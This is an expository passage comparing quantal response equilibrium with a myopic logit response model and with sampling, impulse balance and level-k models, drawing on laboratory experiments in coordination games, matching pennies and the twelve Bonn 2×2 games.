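QRE can sometimes predict where a group will settle. The following predictions for the first Zurich experiment assume that students of the same type use the same probabilities and that λ = 1.5. With P = 1, two QREs are stable under repeated logit response, and in both of them nearly everyone chooses the same colour. Another QRE, in which each student chooses their preferred colour 82% of the time, is unstable. With P = 3, the only QRE has everyone choosing their preferred colour 99% of the time, and it is stable.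 The stable QREs match what all six groups did, so the myopic model predicts the final outcome no better than they do, but it better describes the cascade that led there.

Average behaviour in other coordination games also fits QRE without ruling out the myopic model. In *An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination*, randomly matched subjects chose how much effort to make. They made less effort when effort cost more, even though the set of Nash equilibria stayed the same and noiseless best-response dynamics predict no change. Average effort in the final periods fitted a generalisation of Nash equilibrium with one noise parameter.

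Myopic players with logit noise would also respond to the cost of effort. Suppose two people each choose an effort of 1 or 2, and each receives the lower of the two efforts minus c times their own effort. At λ = 5, myopic players choose the high effort 91% of the time if c = 0.25 and 9% if c = 0.75. The QRE frequencies are 97% and 3%.

Other results count against the myopic model's long-run predictions. Its stationary distribution favours the risk-dominant equilibrium in games like the stag hunt, even if another equilibrium pays everyone more. Frey, Corten and Buskens (2012), in *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, found that experienced subjects coordinated on the equilibrium with the higher payoffs. Inexperienced groups reached coordination by adapting to one another, and the shape of the network didn't affect how likely they were to reach it. Subjects' reactions to deviations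 from an established equilibrium also cast doubt on the idea that noise favours the risk-dominant one. A laboratory session is too short to test a stationary distribution directly, but the effect of experience is hard to explain if people remember only one round. At high λ, QRE allows both the higher-payoff equilibrium and the risk-dominant one, so it is consistent with what experienced subjects did but doesn't predict it.

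## Experiments on games with mixed equilibria

In a coordination game, a group soon settles on one action, and after that the last round predicts the next one well. Players of matching pennies never settle on one action, so an opponent's last action is a poor guide to how often they take each action. The two models therefore predict averages that differ enough for an experiment to distinguish between the models.

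### Ochs's matching pennies

In their original article, McKelvey and Palfrey fitted QRE to several older experiments. One, by Jack Ochs, used the lopsided matching pennies game discussed earlier. The row player earns 4 at Top–Left and 1 at Bottom–Right, and Nash equilibrium predicts that the row player chooses Top half the time and the column player chooses Left 20% of the time.

*Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) describes the set-up of Ochs's experiment. Sixteen subjects kept the same role throughout and played a randomly chosen partner each round. Ochs paid them in lottery tickets, and a point was worth four times as much to a column player as to a row player. McKelvey and Palfrey converted the points into 1982 US cents, so using the same λ for both players makes the column player's precision per point four times the row player's.

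The QRE figures below are McKelvey and Palfrey's, as Bland and Turocy replicated them. The myopic figures are newly calculated from the same payoffs, also using the λ that makes the data most likely. The linear equations for myopic frequencies still hold when players change partners, because each player responds to one observed action.

| Rounds | Observed Top, Left | QRE Top, Left | QRE λ | Myopic Top, Left | Myopic λ |
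|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.53, 0.37 | 0.62, 0.38 | 1.85 | 0.57, 0.43 | 3.6 |
| 17–32 | 0.57, 0.39 | 0.61, 0.41 | 1.57 | 0.58, 0.42 | 2.9 |
| 33–48 | 0.61, 0.30 | 0.61, 0.30 | 3.31 | 0.59, 0.42 | 2.5 |
| 49–52 | 0.46, 0.29 | 0.50, 0.20 | ∞ | 0.57, 0.43 | 3.8 |

In the first 32 rounds, the myopic rule comes slightly closer to the data than QRE, which predicts too much Top. If each block of 16 rounds contained 128 independent plays, the data would be only about twice as likely under the myopic fits as under the QRE fits.

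After that, QRE fits much better. Column players chose Left about 30% of the time, and with a common λ the myopic frequency of Left never falls below 0.42. Over all 52 rounds, the data are more than 100 times as likely under the QRE fits as under the myopic ones. Gambit's *Quantal response equilibria*, the documentation of a program for solving games, also counts 128 plays per block. Its log-likelihoods are exactly a tenth the size of those in the 1995 article, so the ratios here are based on the more cautious count.

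### Separate precisions for the two players

The myopic rule might do better if row and column players could differ in precision. It doesn't do much better, and the reason is simple. The column player earns either 1 or 0, so a myopic one chooses Right after Top with some probability c, and Left after Bottom with the same probability c, where c is at least one half. If row players choose Top with frequency x, the frequency of Right is

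cx + (1 − c)(1 − x).

When row players choose Top more than half the time, myopic column players cannot choose Right more often than that. When row players choose Top less than half the time, myopic column players cannot choose Right more than half the time.

Ochs's subjects broke this limit in every block. In the first three, they chose Right 63%, 61% and 70% of the time, and Top 53%, 57% and 61%. In the last four rounds, they chose Right 72% of the time and Top 46%. Over the whole experiment, Right exceeded Top by 9 percentage points, or 2.7 standard errors if all 416 plays were independent. They were not quite independent, since only 16 people made all the choices. The limit holds for any precision of either player, and for any attitude to risk because the column player's payoff takes only two values.

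QRE, by contrast, can fit the first three blocks exactly if the players have separate precisions. This is weak evidence for QRE because two free parameters then fit two frequencies, and a model with enough freedom can match almost anything, as with the unrestricted noise that Haile and colleagues studied. An exact fit to the first block would also require column players to be about 20 times as precise as row players, with payoffs measured in cents, which is hard to believe. The closeness of QRE's fit with a single λ is stronger evidence.

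### How much the estimates of λ mean

McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates seem to show play becoming more precise until it reaches Nash equilibrium, but the last step is based on only four rounds. In those rounds, both sides chose the worse action more than half the time. Column players chose Left only 29% of the time, which was still often enough to make Top the better choice for row players. Row players chose Top only 46% of the time, and that frequency made Left the better choice for column players.

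Bland and Turocy show how much the conclusion depends on the method. McKelvey and Palfrey searched along the curve of QREs for the point that made the data most likely. A quicker method calculates each action's expected payoff from the observed frequencies, then fits the logit rule to those payoffs. For the four blocks, it gives λ = 1.01, 1.52, 3.34 and 0. The last estimate implies that players chose each action with equal probability in the last four rounds, whereas McKelvey and Palfrey's method implies perfectly precise play in those rounds.

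Even the earlier changes may be due to chance. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, simulated 100 samples of 50 plays in this game with a true λ of 1.5. Estimates of λ found by searching along the QRE curve ranged from 0 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of 0.78. The fall from 1.85 to 1.57 in Ochs's data is well within this kind of error.

The estimates also differ between games. Turocy reports that McKelvey and Palfrey found λ ≈ 1.3 for O'Neill's four-action game and λ ≈ 0.25 for Rapoport and Boebel's five-action game, again per 1982 cent. A forecast for the second game based on the first value would have predicted much more precise play than occurred.

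### Safe and risky actions

Goeree and colleagues argue that QRE predicts too strong a response to large prizes because it leaves out risk aversion. A risk-averse player values a prize of 4 less than four times as much as a prize of 1. Paying players in lottery tickets should in theory remove this effect, but Goeree and colleagues conclude that it did not in Ochs's experiment.

They tested the idea with a game in which each player has a safe action and a risky one:

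| | Left (safe) | Right (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| **Up (safe)** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Down (risky)** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

In the Nash equilibrium for risk-neutral players, Up and Right each have probability 0.53. Goeree and colleagues prove that in any QRE with risk-neutral players, the probability of Right is at least one half. In six sessions with 10 to 12 subjects each, people played ten rounds with random partners. They chose Right only 35% of the time, and Left was the more common choice in every session.

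Risk-neutral myopic players would not produce this result either. Solving their equations for this game shows that they also choose Right at least half the time at every λ. Explaining the result therefore requires an additional assumption in both models.

Goeree and colleagues added a utility function in which an amount of money x is worth x^(1 − r), where r measures risk aversion. With r = 0.44 and the λ they estimated, the QRE frequencies are 0.47 for Up and 0.35 for Right, which match the observed ones. Again there were two parameters and two frequencies, so the match proves little. Separate fits to Ochs's games and to another set of matching-pennies games are stronger evidence, because they gave nearly the same r, 0.42 and 0.43. The same subjects' choices between lotteries gave a lower estimate, 0.31, but that value still predicts play close to theirs.

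With r = 0.44, myopic players with a common λ choose Right at least 43% of the time. That is too often, but Goeree and colleagues estimated this r assuming that QRE was correct. With a larger r, the myopic frequency can also fall to 35%. This game is therefore good evidence for risk aversion but doesn't separate the two models as Ochs's game does.

### Twelve games in Bonn

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, used twelve games with only a mixed equilibrium, six of them constant-sum, because one or two games may happen to suit a particular model. They divided 864 students in Bonn into 108 independent groups of eight, with twelve groups for each constant-sum game and six for each of the others. In each group, four people played the row role and four the column role for 200 rounds, with random partners from within the group.

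Subjects knew both players' payoffs and learned their partner's choice after each round. They could not take notes. In the first game the payoffs were:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| **Down** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

Selten and Chmura compared five predictions of average behaviour. Two were Nash equilibrium and QRE, with one λ for all twelve games. The third was action-sampling equilibrium, in which players make exact best responses to a few observed actions. The other two need some explanation:

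- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, a player recalls several rounds in which they chose each of their own actions, and then takes the action that earned more in its sample.
- In impulse balance equilibrium, a player who took the worse action in a round feels a pull towards the other one. The pull equals the payoff they missed, and any loss compared with what they could have had for certain counts twice. At equilibrium, the average pulls in the two directions are equal.

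In the first game, the row player can secure at least 9 by choosing Down. Choosing Up when the column player chooses Right yields 0 instead of 10, which creates a pull of 19 towards Down, made up of 10 for the forgone payoff and 9 for falling short of the secure payoff. Choosing Down when the column player chooses Left creates a pull of only 1 towards Up. Balancing the pulls for both players gives predictions of 7% for Up and 58% for Left, compared with 9% and 91% in Nash equilibrium. Subjects chose Up 8% of the time and Left 69%.

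Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, QRE and Nash equilibrium. Some of the differences among the first three could have been due to chance, but all three did significantly better than QRE and Nash equilibrium at the 1% level. For action sampling, they tried sample sizes from two to ten, and seven worked best. For payoff sampling, the best sample size was six rounds with each action.

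### The correction and the reply

This ranking seemed to be strong evidence against QRE. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) then reanalysed the data in a comment with the same title. After correcting several errors, they found that Nash equilibrium fitted worst and the other four predictions fitted about equally well.

The value of λ was an important part of the problem. Selten and Chmura had reported 8.84 as the best single value, which makes QRE almost identical to Nash equilibrium, but it cannot have been the best because λ = 1 fits the data much better. The mean over all twelve games of the summed squared errors in the two average frequencies is 0.021 for Selten and Chmura's QRE predictions, 0.005 for QREs recalculated with λ = 1, and 0.025 for Nash equilibrium.

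Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), a reply with the same title, admitted the errors but did not accept that the four predictions were equally good. In a new statistical test, none of the comparisons favoured QRE. Over all games, payoff sampling beat QRE at the 5% level and action sampling beat it at the 10% level. Impulse balance beat QRE only in the non-constant-sum games.

Little of the original ranking holds up after this exchange, except Nash equilibrium's last place. Significance at the 10% level is weak support for preferring action sampling to QRE, especially after so many comparisons, though the test does count against the claim that QRE is the best of the four.

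The two sides also disagreed about loss aversion. Brunner and colleagues pointed out that impulse balance already includes it. In data from other experiments, the sampling models and QRE did better than impulse balance once they included it too. Selten and colleagues replied that in their twelve games, adding loss aversion made the sampling models worse and made no significant difference to QRE overall. So loss aversion doesn't explain the success of impulse balance in those games.

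A more basic disagreement concerns parameters. Selten and Chmura insisted on one λ for all games because, with only two frequencies to predict, fitting λ to each game "does half the job". They wanted a theory that would calculate λ from the payoffs, which Compte later tried to provide with a model of unstable learning. The reply lists four estimates of each parameter that Brunner and colleagues made from three data sets, one of which they used both with and without loss aversion. The λ of QRE ranged from 0 to 3.62 and the sample size in action sampling from 1 to 12, so neither looks like a stable feature of human behaviour.

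### One observation or several

Nobody in this dispute tested the myopic rule, but it can be tested with the published averages. In the first Bonn game, Up is the better response to Left, so a myopic row player who has just seen Left chooses Up at least half the time, whatever their precision. Column players chose Left 69% of the time, so under the rule, row players would have chosen Up at least 34% of the time, but they chose it 8% of the time.

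This test requires only that people respond to one observed action and choose the better response at least as often as the worse one. The logit formula need not hold, and the two players' precision can differ. The observed averages fail the test in eight of the twelve games, although in one of those the frequency of Up falls short by only half a percentage point.

Adding the logit formula gives full predictions, which the table compares with the observed frequencies of Up and Left in the six constant-sum games. The QRE and myopic columns are new calculations. For the myopic rule, λ = 0.4 is roughly the best single value across the games, and for QRE, λ = 1 is close to the best.

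| Game | Observed | Nash | QRE, λ = 1 | Sample of seven | Myopic, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08, 0.69 | 0.09, 0.91 | 0.04, 0.63 | 0.06, 0.66 | 0.27, 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.22, 0.53 | 0.18, 0.73 | 0.16, 0.57 | 0.19, 0.62 | 0.37, 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.79 | 0.27, 0.91 | 0.17, 0.76 | 0.14, 0.75 | 0.33, 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.29, 0.74 | 0.36, 0.82 | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.29, 0.68 | 0.38, 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.33, 0.66 | 0.36, 0.73 | 0.31, 0.65 | 0.29, 0.68 | 0.41, 0.51 |
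| 6 | 0.45, 0.60 | 0.46, 0.64 | 0.42, 0.61 | 0.45, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.52 |

Over all twelve games, the myopic rule has a mean squared error of 0.043, or about 0.035 if row and column players have different precisions. Both errors are larger than the 0.025 for Nash equilibrium, which everyone in the dispute ranked last. Action sampling with seven observations has an error of 0.006.

The success of sampling models therefore does not support the myopic rule, even though both assume that people respond to observed actions. If players observe only one action and make an exact best response to it, row players choose Up as often as column players choose Left, and column players choose Left as often as row players choose Down. In all twelve games, the only solution is for everyone to choose each action half the time. The sampling model fits because players see enough actions to notice that one is much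 more common than the other.

The lowest estimate in the reply, a sample size of 1, doesn't change this. It probably comes from the game with safe and risky actions, which Brunner and colleagues also reanalysed. In that game, QRE without risk aversion predicts a probability of Right on the wrong side of one half, so it fits best at λ = 0, where both actions are equally likely. Action sampling with a sample size of 1 makes the same prediction.

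The data don't show that people remember seven rounds, because QRE with λ = 1 fits about as well as a sample of seven. In QRE, players know the true frequencies but respond to them noisily. The sample of seven could also come from any past rounds, not necessarily the last seven.

Impulse balance illustrates how information from the last round may still matter. Each impulse depends only on what has just happened, but it shifts a player's existing tendency a little instead of determining the next choice. Selten and Chmura modeled only the point where the impulses balance, not the adjustment. But people who adjust gradually can react to every round and still end up with averages that no myopic player would produce.

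### Games played once

The myopic rule makes no prediction for games that people play only once. For those games, the main alternatives to QRE are models in which people reason for only a step or two.

In a level-k model, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players respond to level 0, and level-2 players respond to level 1. In Ochs's game, a level-1 row player expects Left half the time and chooses Top, which has an expected payoff of 2, compared with 0.5 for Bottom. A level-2 column player expects this and chooses Right. Like QRE, the model therefore predicts Top more than half the time and Left less than half the time, but it does not assume that anyone's beliefs are correct. Its level-2 column players believe that Top is nearly certain, and Friedman and Ward's column players made a similar mistake when the prize was large.

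In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) compared such models with QRE on ten published data sets, which contain 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They estimated each model's parameters on nine tenths of the games and scored its predictions on the rest, so fitting chance patterns did not improve a flexible model's score. Where a game had several QREs, they used the one on the principal branch.

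QRE predicted better than a level-k model and the cognitive hierarchy model in about half of the data sets, but both did better than QRE on the pooled data. Both are models of limited reasoning without payoff-sensitive errors. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players respond to a mixture of all lower levels. The most accurate of the established models was quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson had proposed in 1994. It combines limited reasoning with payoff-sensitive errors, since players reason for at most two steps and respond with the logit rule at each step.

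This result supports QRE's logit rule but not its assumption that players hold correct beliefs about one another. People do seem to make an error less often when it would lower their payoff more, but the model predicts better without the assumption of correct beliefs. This agrees with the evidence on stated beliefs, where players often misjudged opponents they had never seen play.

The estimated levels should be interpreted with caution. In the cognitive hierarchy model, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated that people take between 0.51 and 0.59 steps of reasoning on average, far below the 1.5 that its inventors recommended. At 0.55 steps, the model treats 58% of people as choosing at random. It assumes that the others never make mistakes, so part of that 58% may reflect ordinary errors. Wright and Leyton-Brown also found that the parameters of quantal level-k took values that didn't fit their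 intended meaning. A simpler two-parameter version predicted better.

Nash equilibrium did much worse than any of these models in most data sets. In 82% of the games, someone took an action that has probability zero in every Nash equilibrium, so Wright and Leyton-Brown had to add random errors to the equilibrium predictions before they could score them.

The data include ten games from a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt, who paired games in which people played close to Nash equilibrium with slight variations in which they did not. Nash equilibrium did better on the first kind, but even there it predicted well only if one knew in advance which of several equilibria to use. Its average performance over all the equilibria was poor.
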